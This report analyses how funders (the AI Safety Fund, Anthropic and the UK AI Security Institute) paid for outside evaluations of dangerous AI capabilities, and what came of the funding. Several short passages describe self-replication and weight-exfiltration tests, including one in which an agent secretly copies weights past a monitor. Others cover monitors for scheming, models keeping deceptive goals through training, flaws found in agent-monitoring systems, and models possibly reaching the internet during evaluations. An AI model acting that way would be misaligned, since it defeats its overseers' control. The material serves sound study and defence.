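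Those letter grades are the weakest part of the results. One of the three measures behind them is the share of answers that were either harmful or both accurate and complete. The paper gives this share as 47.6% overall but at least 75.9% in each of the nine categories, which is impossible because the overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The overall figure is more plausible, since the separate ratings imply that at most about 60% of answers could qualify. The grades also don't match the printed scale for converting percentages to letters. Under that scale, the model's C on this measure, by the cautious standard, would be an F. Neither problem affects the 10% and 1% figures.

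Ackerman's team recommends testing a model both with and without its safeguards, but because of the fund's limit on its grantees, the pilot had no access to a version without them. This probably had little effect on the number of answers, because the model refused so few prompts, though safeguards can also make a model's answers vaguer. If a model refused most of the benchmark, an evaluator without access to that version would have few answers to rate.

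A more basic limitation is that nobody in the pilot used the answers. The team inferred uplift from how hard it was to find the same information by search, whereas an uplift study compares people who have a model with people who do not. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum said it was funding such a study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. A review by an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would determine whether and when the results were released.

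The bacterial benchmark went through a similar review. Nemesys Insights had finished it by June 2025, and the three papers appeared on 9 December. The team restricted the list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because the tasks in sequence could serve as a blueprint, and withheld details of four of the nine categories. People with an established record in AI safety can ask for the full outline. Secrecy also helps the measurement, because developers cannot train a model on answers that are not online. However, experts have to rate every answer, which takes longer than marking a multiple-choice test but much less time than a red-teaming exercise.

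Ackerman's team recommends combining the benchmark with red teaming because they do not think it is enough by itself. The benchmark covers only bacteria and does not test AI agents or models connected to automated laboratories. Its developers had never planned a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases, and a real attacker might think of something they did not.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), in which other researchers propose their own way to assess biological risk, calls the bacterial framework an important step toward realistic threat scenarios. It also criticizes the framework for being organized around tasks and lacking an explicit scale for how misuse escalates. The paper used WMDP for its own comparison, as the most standard benchmark available. Teams that must justify their results to others have good reason to choose a well-known test, which makes it hard for a new benchmark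 with restricted access to displace a public one.

### The calls of late 2024

The AI Safety Fund's open competition consisted of three calls for proposals. The fund expected to support a combined eight to ten projects on biosecurity and cybersecurity, and more if the proposals were good enough. Universities, nonprofits, individuals and for-profit companies with a social mission could all apply.

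| Call | Open for applications | Maximum grant | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | $600,000 | Whether models can help to conceal weapons work or obtain pathogens; risks from combining models with biological design tools; misuse of models as research assistants; removing hazardous knowledge from models; safeguards that resist tampering |
| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | $600,000 | Realistic tests of hacking; uplift studies; phishing and other attacks that deceive people; forecasts of AI's effect on security |
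| AI agent verification and evaluation | 16 December 2024 to 31 January 2025 | $500,000 | Identity systems for agents; oversight after deployment; unexpected behavior; ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems; authentication of synthetic media |

The cybersecurity call was the closest to pure evaluation. It asked for uplift studies with participants from relevant backgrounds and robust comparison groups. Such a study might compare people who have an AI model with people who have other software, an internet connection or an expert coach. This design is demanding, but it lets researchers test whether the model is better than the help that was already available, which a simple comparison with unaided people cannot do.

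The other two calls covered defenses as well as tests. Two of the six topics in the biosecurity call were about making models safer, by removing knowledge from them or by making their safeguards harder to remove after release. Despite its title, the call on agents was largely about infrastructure, such as cryptographic identities that would let a business check which agent it was dealing with.

Projects had to finish within a year, half the maximum in Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. The largest possible grant was a fifth of the top of Open Philanthropy's expected range. A year is enough to write a benchmark, as Nemesys Insights had shown, but leaves little time to repeat a controlled trial on a newer model.

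Reviewers also scored proposals on how openly the team would share its work. The AI Safety Fund preferred open-source licenses, but applicants could argue for limited access if release would risk harm or compromise privacy. This exception is sensible for biology, where a team might need it for work like the bacterial benchmark, but it leaves reviewers much discretion in weighing possible harm against the benefit of letting others check the work. Applicants also had to explain how they would handle sensitive results, including unexpected ones.

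### The Forum takes over

In June 2025, about five months after the first deadline, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and has managed it directly since.

The change weakened one of the fund's original protections, independent administration. According to an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, Meridian administered the money independently. The current version lists the Forum itself as the administrator. The Forum's annual report lists six board members, who come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Applicants had submitted their proposals to a fund described as independent of its funders, but the final announcement came from an organization that those funders had founded and helped to govern.

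The AI Safety Fund presented the move to direct management by the Forum as an advantage. According to the notice on its website, the Forum had a close connection to the leading developers and could align research spending with emerging priorities in AI safety. This argument has some merit, because developers know which tests they need and have to use them. But that closeness was also the reason for having a separate administrator. Running a grant program does not make the Forum the judge of its members' safety, and its grantees include organizations that specialize in finding flaws in AI models. Still, applicants now have to trust the industry body without the buffer that the earlier arrangement provided.

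The Forum awarded the grants in November 2025 and announced them on 11 December, nearly eleven months after the first deadline. Meridian's closure explains at most part of the delay, since five months had already passed when it gave notice. Because models change so quickly, an applicant who had designed a test in January around the abilities of agents at the time might have to redesign it before starting. A small team also could not easily hold a post open for that long.

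### The 2025 grants

The Frontier Model Forum chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. The projects received more than $5.2 million in total, an average of about $470,000 each. The Forum's announcement lists the recipients and project titles but not the individual amounts. The last column of this table is a judgment based on the titles.

| Recipient | Project | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
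| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Evaluation |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Evaluation |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Evaluation (benchmark) |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools | Evaluation (uplift study) |
| Nemesys Insights | "ICS" benchmark and human uplift study | Evaluation (benchmark and uplift study) |
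| SecureBio | Agents' execution of tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Evaluation |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer | Evaluation |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming by AI agents | Safeguard |
| California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of biological threats that use protein mimicry | Detection tool |
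| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents | Oversight method |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of language models | Study of AI behavior |

Seven of the 11 projects are evaluations. The Apollo project concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers would reject. A monitor for scheming is a safeguard that runs while an agent works, but building a good one requires testing it on agents that misbehave. The Toronto project could include tests, but its title describes research on how models influence one another. In the Nemesys Insights title, ICS probably stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations and factories.

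Two of the recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had also received money in 2024 and had each delivered a benchmark, so the fund had good evidence that they could do the work. FutureHouse and the University of Illinois had grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. Four of the seven evaluation projects therefore went to institutions that one of the two funders had already supported, even though the competition was open and drew over 100 entries. The Forum's list of invited research areas included synthetic content, but the topic appears in none of the titles.

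The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The executive director's letter in the annual report puts the amount allocated at more than $10 million, and the report does not explain the difference. If the fund's size is $12 million, the larger estimate, up to $2.8 million could remain, minus administrative costs. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. This differs from the broad support for evaluation and red teaming that the donors announced in 2023.

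If the 2025 projects began soon after the awards, the one-year limit gave them until about the end of 2026 to finish. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark designed by SecureBio, closely matches the theme of SecureBio's second grant, though this does not prove that the fund paid for it. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can carry out some of the practical steps in assembling viral DNA, rather than only answer questions about them.

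Unlike the bacterial benchmark, *ABC-Bench* tests models as agents and compares them with people. SecureBio gave the same tasks to biologists with doctorates, at least a year's experience in molecular biology and at least two in coding. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that called for biological creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI is widening access to certain technical steps, not that it would let a novice complete all of them.

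## Anthropic's 2024 initiative to fund outside evaluations

Anthropic opened its own program on 1 July 2024. It had already given money to the AI Safety Fund, where a separate administrator ran the competition. In the new program, Anthropic set the topics, picked the proposals and planned to use the results itself. It invited proposals in three areas and gave priority to tests that would show which of its safety levels a new model had reached.

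### Safety levels and the missing tests

Anthropic loosely based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level describes what a model can do and the precautions the company has to take. Under the policy in force in mid-2024, ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine or textbook offers. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with those sources, or if it could act autonomously at a low level. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to show that expert red-teamers could not get seriously harmful help from it. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, against theft. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

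To decide whether a model "substantially" raised the risk, Anthropic had to know what an attacker could already do with a search engine and how much more they could do with the model. This takes weapons specialists and experienced hackers, and public tests were not much help. Anthropic complained that hacking tests were often too simple or had online solutions that a model could have learned in training. It wanted new "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They would cover finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving to other computers on the network, at a level close to that of well-resourced, often state-backed hacking groups.

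Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could greatly help novices or experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether it could design weapons more harmful than existing ones. It told applicants to focus on the steps that hold people back. If would-be attackers usually fail at growing a pathogen, a test should measure whether a model can help them grow one rather than whether it can name pathogens.

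Tests of autonomy were to compare models with junior, median and expert research engineers. They would also check whether a model could acquire money and computing power or copy its own weights out of the company.

Anthropic was less specific about other risks. On national security, it asked applicants to work out who might misuse a model and how, and then to find a way to measure the threat. On persuasion, it named two problems that would have to be solved before anyone could write a benchmark: explaining how a persuasive model would raise real-world risk above its current level, and separating the model's influence from everything else that sways people. Anthropic also wanted tests for models that might deceive people in pursuit of dangerous goals, because its own research had found that models could keep such goals through safety training.

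### Requests beyond the safety levels

Much of the second area had little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and longer tasks, hard enough to challenge graduate students. It was especially interested in things people learn only by working in a laboratory, such as how to rescue a failed procedure. A test of that skill can measure how useful a model is to scientists, which can help to sell the model. It can also help to assess risk, because a model that can rescue a student's experiment might also rescue a weapon-maker's.

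Open Philanthropy had excluded refusals from its 2023 call, but Anthropic asked for tests of classifiers, the programs that screen a model's output for harmful material. Anthropic wanted to know how well classifiers could pick out the truly harmful answers without also blocking those that biologists and security staff need for their work.

Anthropic also pointed out that most of the world's languages had no capability benchmarks. The societal impacts it listed included bias, over-reliance, attachment to AI, economic effects and homogenization. Each topic got one short entry, and the launch-day press gave them little space.

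The third area, tools and methods, might have mattered most if it had worked. Anthropic proposed three kinds of project:

- **Software for experts who cannot code.** A virologist could write a test on such a platform, get feedback on whether it was sound and export it in a usable format.
- **Datasets for checking AI graders.** Each item would have a question, several sample answers, the correct score for each answer and the scoring rules. Researchers could then measure how often an AI grader agreed with the correct scores.
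- **Large uplift trials.** Anthropic imagined regular trials with thousands of participants. It offered to support networks of motivated participants and software for running the trials.

AI graders that matched human experts would ease the conflict between difficulty and cost by making open-ended questions nearly as cheap to mark as multiple choice.

The trials also need to be large for statistical reasons. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a laboratory task unaided and 10% complete it with a model. Even though the model doubles the success rate, a trial needs more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few academic teams can recruit that many people who will work hard at a long task.

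### Ten principles and a preference for volume

Anthropic ended its announcement with ten principles for building evaluations, which it had learned by trial and error. It recommended that subject experts write or review the questions and that experts also take the test. It advised builders to look beyond multiple choice and to document how they made the test and where it may mislead, preferably using a shared software standard. It also suggested starting with one to five questions, running a model on them and reading the transcripts, since builders will frequently find that the test is too easy or doesn't measure what they intended.

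Anthropic's other criteria reflect the needs of a company that tests models constantly. A test should be hard enough to measure capabilities at ASL-3 or ASL-4, or at the level of a human expert. Its contents should not appear in the model's training data. It should run automatically with little setup, and 1,000 or 10,000 items are better than 100, other things being equal.

Using more questions reduces chance error. If a model gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 questions, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. With the twenty hard tasks that Open Philanthropy would have accepted, it is about 22 points. The size of the margin matters when a company has to decide whether a new model is slightly more dangerous than the last.

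More questions make a test's scores more precise but do not improve its construct validity, which is whether it measures the intended skill. Open Philanthropy had accepted slow, hand-graded tasks to change skeptics' minds, whereas Anthropic wanted tests its staff could run repeatedly. Still, Anthropic said that good tests with few questions were also valuable, and both funders wanted tests on which a high score would alarm experts.

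The tenth principle was that a high score should worry experts, and Anthropic admitted that most tests failed it. When models did well, experts usually decided that the result was not enough to worry them. This is awkward for a company that has committed to taking precautions when a model reaches a threshold, because if experts judge a test too weak after a model passes it, the company writes a harder one and delays the precautions. Even if the experts are right every time, this looks much the same from outside as a company avoiding its own threshold, which is a good reason to have outsiders write the test in advance.

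### How the arrangement worked

Anthropic reviewed proposals as they arrived. Successful applicants would build a pilot within a few weeks, according to the application page quoted in The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. If the pilot went well, Anthropic would pay for a larger version or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. This arrangement is closer to procurement than to a research grant. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) reports that the company had also hired a full-time coordinator and might invest in or acquire promising projects.

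Because a test usually needs several rounds of revision, Anthropic also offered help from its own employees, including its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models; its finetuning team, which trains models further after their initial training; and its trust and safety staff.

Anthropic's help with test design addressed a real shortage, since a specialist in nerve agents may never have seen how a language model fails. It also brought the people who train Claude close to the tests that would be used on it. A trainer who knows what a test rewards may steer training toward it without meaning to cheat. The announcement included no rule for keeping test items away from the training staff. If Anthropic pays for a test, helps design it and then runs it, the test is third-party only in that an outsider wrote it.

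### Reception and results

The trade press raised the conflict of interest at once. SiliconANGLE warned that a company gains commercially if it can use new benchmarks as proof that its models are better, and that researchers might have to accept definitions of safety they disagreed with. BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) pointed out that Anthropic had just promoted Claude 3.5 Sonnet using internal tests, and doubted whether Google and OpenAI would accept benchmarks from a rival's program. Lin's *Anthropic to fund the creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* questioned the impartiality of the funded projects and reported that some experts think focusing on catastrophic risks distracts from more pressing regulatory problems.

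The commercial worry applies most to the science and general capability tests, where a high score is good publicity. On a weapons test the company gains from a low score, so the danger is a test that understates what the model can do. The complaint about definitions applies to the safety-level tests, which had to match Anthropic's policy, but hardly to the requests on societal impacts or languages, where applicants had a lot of freedom.

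Anthropic said the money was meant to "elevate the entire field of AI safety" and provide tools for everyone. Consistent with that aim, the application page said developers could share their tests with governments, researchers and other laboratories, or sell them. Still, The Stack could not tell whether Anthropic would absorb the best projects or let them spread. It asked the company but received no immediate reply.

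The initiative's results are hard to establish. Anthropic did not announce the total funding or the size of awards, and it did not publish a list of grantees with the call. Individual teams may have thanked the company in their papers, but without a list outsiders cannot tell what share of the money went to safety-level evaluations or whether any went to the multilingual and societal evaluations Anthropic requested. Other programs are easier to trace. For example, Open Philanthropy funded Cybench, which Anthropic later included in its hacking tests.

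### Evaluators inside the company in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was working with outside evaluators much more closely than it had by paying for tests. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, it saw some unredacted internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

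Outside testing also created risks. In August 2026, IT Brief New Zealand reported on incidents during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had run with a partner, Irregular. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found transcripts suggesting that models might have reached the internet, and it planned tighter control over partners' test environments.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The first was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work goes to Faculty, an Accenture business that won an AI Safety Fund grant in 2025. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, far more than the entire AI Safety Fund.

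Anthropic pays for outside evaluations directly, although it said that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture, the evaluator in question, is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but a firm that builds its business on Claude has reasons to want Claude to look safe.

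METR has a stronger funding position. It relies on donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though AI companies give it large amounts of free computing credit. It raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an internal report under older terms that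 let Anthropic block the review's publication altogether, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

The first major result of the closer access came out on 5 November. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, had worked at Anthropic since 12 August and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

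METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only information in the predefined categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted evidence. It could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

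A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the material could speed up other developers and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

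Some critics think the arrangement is weak however much METR gets to see. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges wrote a month before the October terms, but Anthropic can still withdraw access under them. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, while METR relies on an agreement with the company.

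Ajeya Cotra, who drafted Open Philanthropy's 2023 call and now works at METR, argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would undermine human control. Even an evaluator working inside Anthropic still needs the good tests that the company sought in 2024.

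Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

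## The UK AI Security Institute's bounties, contracts and grants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the only one of the four funders whose main job is testing other organizations' models. It bought many of its tests to run itself, while Open Philanthropy paid for tests that companies and governments would run.

AISI has worked with outsiders in four ways. Under a contract, it specifies the work and pays a supplier an agreed price to do it. The bounty it opened in November 2024 paid anyone who designed and built a good enough test. Its grants support researchers who choose their own question within a broad theme. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests.

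### Why a government tester buys tests

Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science ministry employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023 to lead the team that became the institute. By May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers. It was one of the world's largest groups of its kind, but it had to cover hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and the safeguards that companies put on their models.

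The AI Security Institute also had little time to test each model. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes a plan for three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first because they take only a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two working on the model by hand. If the testers are still concerned, experts probe the model for several weeks, and the institute may run an uplift study.

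This plan depends on having automated tests ready before the model arrives. If AISI has no test for an ability, nothing prompts a closer look at it. One or two tests per field aren't enough either, because AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. In the Contracts Finder entry for the £2.3 million evaluation fund, AISI describes the fund's purpose as "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite".

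AISI fills some of the gaps with public benchmarks such as Cybench and LAB-Bench. Developers may have trained their models on these benchmarks, so AISI also needs its own tasks.

Buying tests also lets AISI divide the work according to what each side knows. Its staff can use secret information about likely attackers, which they cannot share with most researchers. Outsiders can build tests that don't require this information, such as a test of whether an agent can rent a server and copy files onto it.

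### Research contracts

AISI was buying tests by contract within about three months of its launch. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at the time, and DSIT published the award notices. DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) dates from January 2024 and its *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024) from February. DSIT (2024) also announced a contract for "tool-enabled" biology evaluations, presumably tests in which a model can use software as well as answer questions.

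AISI has also sought outside help with calibrating automated graders, as part of a tender listed in Stotles' *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*. AISI calibrates a grader by comparing its marks with those of human experts, which for chemistry and biology requires people with rare knowledge to mark many answers. A contract suits this field because AISI can vet the supplier and keep the questions secret.

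In July 2025 AISI signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy. According to DSIT's notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 suppliers bid. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value for 10%. DSIT had first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million and did not explain in the notice why it doubled. DSIT bought through a government list of AI suppliers rather than an open call, so a university group that had not joined the list could not bid.

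This contract and the one for the evaluation fund total £7.3 million, nearly as much as the planned budget of the Systemic Safety Grants. The public can learn less about the contracts than about the grants, because the notices list suppliers, prices and general purposes but not the tests that AISI received. AISI has a good reason to withhold the tests, since published tests soon lose their value, but this means outsiders cannot judge whether the £5 million bought good ones.

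### The bounty

The bounty covered tests of autonomous capabilities, such as whether an AI system could replicate itself across the internet and so escape human oversight. It also covered agent scaffolding, which is the tools, prompting procedures and error handling that help a model act as an agent.

AISI wanted better scaffolding so that its elicitation would not underestimate a model's capabilities. Hogarth reported in May 2024 that AISI's agents were already among the top three entries on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Buying or licensing other people's scaffolds was a way to check whether theirs were better.

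Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) technical staff reviewed. AISI extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because interest was higher than expected. It also offered to match applicants who had similar ideas. Those who reached the second stage had until 15 March 2025 to build their test or scaffold, with feedback from AISI along the way. People building tests received £2,000 for computing at the start of this stage, but the main payment came only if the finished test met AISI's criteria.

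AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. At those rates, a task would take 15 to 150 hours. If the lowest-paid tasks earned the lowest hourly rate and the highest-paid tasks the highest, the range would be 30 to 75 hours, or roughly one to two working weeks.

Including the computing money, a typical award therefore came to £5,000 to £17,000, or about $6,400 to $21,600 at late-2024 exchange rates. A $1 million grant, well within the range Open Philanthropy expected to pay per benchmark, would fund 46 to 157 tasks at that price.

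A million-dollar grant can pay several people for a year or two to build one realistic environment, write a connected set of tasks for it, hire professionals to attempt the tasks, and publish the results for several models. The bounty bought separate tasks from separate people, and one or two weeks is too short to build a convincing simulation of a company's network or to find out how long experts take to complete a task.

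The bounty was not obviously cheaper per task either. Open Philanthropy granted Carnegie Mellon $547,452, and the team's simulated software company has 175 tasks. If the grant covered the whole cost, each task cost about $3,100, half the smallest typical bounty award. A team can reuse one environment for many tasks, but each bounty winner had to start with little more than AISI's template. The bounty's advantage was speed and low risk, since AISI could reject poor work without paying much for it and could get finished tests within about four months of opening the bounty.

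That arrangement put most of the risk on applicants, since anyone whose test fell short kept only the £2,000 for computing, however long they had worked. The hourly rate was high by academic standards, but a researcher who needed a salary would have been better off with a grant. The bounty probably suited people who already had jobs or were still studying.

AISI's bounty page doesn't give the number of submissions or adopted tasks, so it is hard to tell what AISI got for its money. If the £2.3 million evaluation fund paid for the bounty, it could have covered about 135 awards even at the top of the typical range, before administrative costs. But the fund's description also mentions research on harmful requests and on ways around safeguards, so some of the money may have gone to that research.

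*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published after its change of name, describes a benchmark that closely matches what the bounty asked for. The benchmark's 50 tasks cover the separate abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. In one task, an agent must secretly copy out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, and another model monitors it for suspicious behavior. AISI describes the benchmark as its own and does not mention the bounty, so outsiders cannot know whether it includes any bounty tasks.

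### Inspect

AISI had people build for Inspect, which it had released as free, open-source software in May 2024. This kept its staff from having to spend a long time getting outsiders' tests to run. Scaffolds had to be in Inspect's format, and test builders had a template to follow.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks, the solver determines how the model works on them, and the scorer marks the result. In a hacking test, for example, the dataset might hold descriptions of computers to break into. The solver would give the model a command line and let it keep trying, and the scorer would check whether the model found the hidden text. Because the parts are separate, a tester can add a better solver to an old test or use the same solver in many tests. This let AISI buy tasks from some people and scaffolds, which serve as solvers, from others and use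 them together.

The UK government intended Inspect for start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as well as its own staff. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, officials said they hoped Inspect would allow a consistent approach to safety testing around the world.

Other funders had their own reasons to favor a common format. Anthropic's 2024 announcement recommended that applicants write tests for Inspect or in METR's format where possible. A company that pays for outside tests has to run them on models that outsiders may never see, and a common format lets it do so without rewriting each test. Grantees get free tools for running agents and marking answers, so they can spend more of the grant on good tasks. Open Philanthropy had recommended METR's tools in its 2023 call, six months before AISI released Inspect.

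Two laboratories can run the same test in Inspect and get very different results, because testers still choose the solver, the number of attempts and how much computing an agent may use. A shared format therefore does not by itself make scores comparable. Inspect also cannot improve a test's construct validity, though it makes it easier for others to run a badly chosen task, read the transcripts and notice the problem.

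### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on how society could cope with AI rather than on the models themselves, so it excluded most of what the other funders were paying for. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* gives misinformation as an example. Training a model to make fewer false statements was out of scope, but finding ways to build trust in legitimate content, even if AI output stayed unreliable, was in scope.

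Hogarth had given the reasoning in May 2024, when he wrote that many risks would come from using a model in a particular setting and not from the model alone. For example, testing a model cannot show whether a hospital's staff will notice its mistakes.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) required project leaders to be in the UK but allowed up to 30% of a grant to go to partners abroad. Grantees owned what they produced but had to make reasonable efforts to share it and release any software under an open-source license. AISI was looking for groups that it knew little about or had underestimated, whereas the AI Safety Fund's first round was by invitation only. AISI also reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist by lottery.

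More than 300 groups applied for the Systemic Safety Grants. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Each grant was worth up to £200,000, so the 20 would cost at most £4 million, the budget for the first phase.

Most of the projects are about how people and institutions will cope with AI:

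- The Alan Turing Institute's project concerns AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and the public disorder that it might cause.
- Newton's Tree, a health technology company, is working on the oversight of language models in clinics.
- Ulster University is studying the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.
- The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator of workplace safety, is looking at AI in high-hazard environments with a partner company.

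Judging by the titles, three of the 20 projects are evaluation research. An Oxford team is working on evaluating and certifying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. Yali Du at King's College London is evaluating how well groups of AI agents cooperate. Researchers from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology are assessing whether models can work out where someone took a photograph, which could expose people's movements. Two more projects, at Edinburgh and Leeds, study how AI agents behave toward each other and may involve tests.

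Du's project measures how models tend to behave, while the photograph project mainly measures what they can do. The scheme ruled out model-focused work but accepted a few projects on models' behavior, probably because AISI had suggested research on agents that collude.

AISI planned to use the first phase to find promising directions for larger grants in a second phase. The remaining £4.5 million of the £8.5 million budget would have been available for those grants. The later AI Security Institute grants page describes the 20 projects as under way and applications as closed, but does not mention a second phase.

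### What the new name changed

AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, after applications for the Systemic Safety Grants had closed and while people were still building tests for the bounty. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it added work on crime, including a team that AISI runs jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The table compares AISI's published priorities shortly before and after the change.

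| Risk | October 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Part of "misuse" | Separate area |
| Chemical and biological harm | Part of "misuse" | Separate area, "dual-use science" |
| Other crime | A recent addition to "societal impacts" | Separate area |
| AI acting without human oversight | Separate area | Separate area |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | Part of "societal impacts" | Separate area, "human influence" |
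| Effects of widespread use on the economy and society | Subject of the Systemic Safety Grants | Separate area, "societal resilience" |
| Safety of AI's advice to individuals | Part of "societal impacts" | Not listed |
| Bias | Not listed | Excluded |

Bias was part of AISI's 2023 remit, but it was already missing from the institute's list of testing priorities four months before the change of name. This supports the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), who told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted AISI to promote AI use instead, also thought AISI had always focused mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons.

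In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics of the change included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Kyle (2025) addressed such concerns in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee by listing other government programs on bias, including one that supports tools to reduce discrimination. However, AISI is the part of government that companies allow to test models before release. If it leaves bias to other programs, probably nobody in government will look for bias in a model until the public is already using it.

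Kyle also told AISI to test models wherever they came from, "open or closed". This widened its work, though the argument over bias obscured the change. Until then AISI had concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available, and it needed companies' cooperation to test them before release. Anyone can download an open model, so AISI can test one without an agreement with its developer.

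The new name made little difference to the bounty, which was about autonomy. Its effect on the Systemic Safety Grants is harder to judge, because AISI shortlisted some applications before the change, announced the winners after it, and did not publish the rejected proposals. AISI's examples for applicants had included social biases in emergency services and transport, but none of the 20 winning projects mentions bias in its title.

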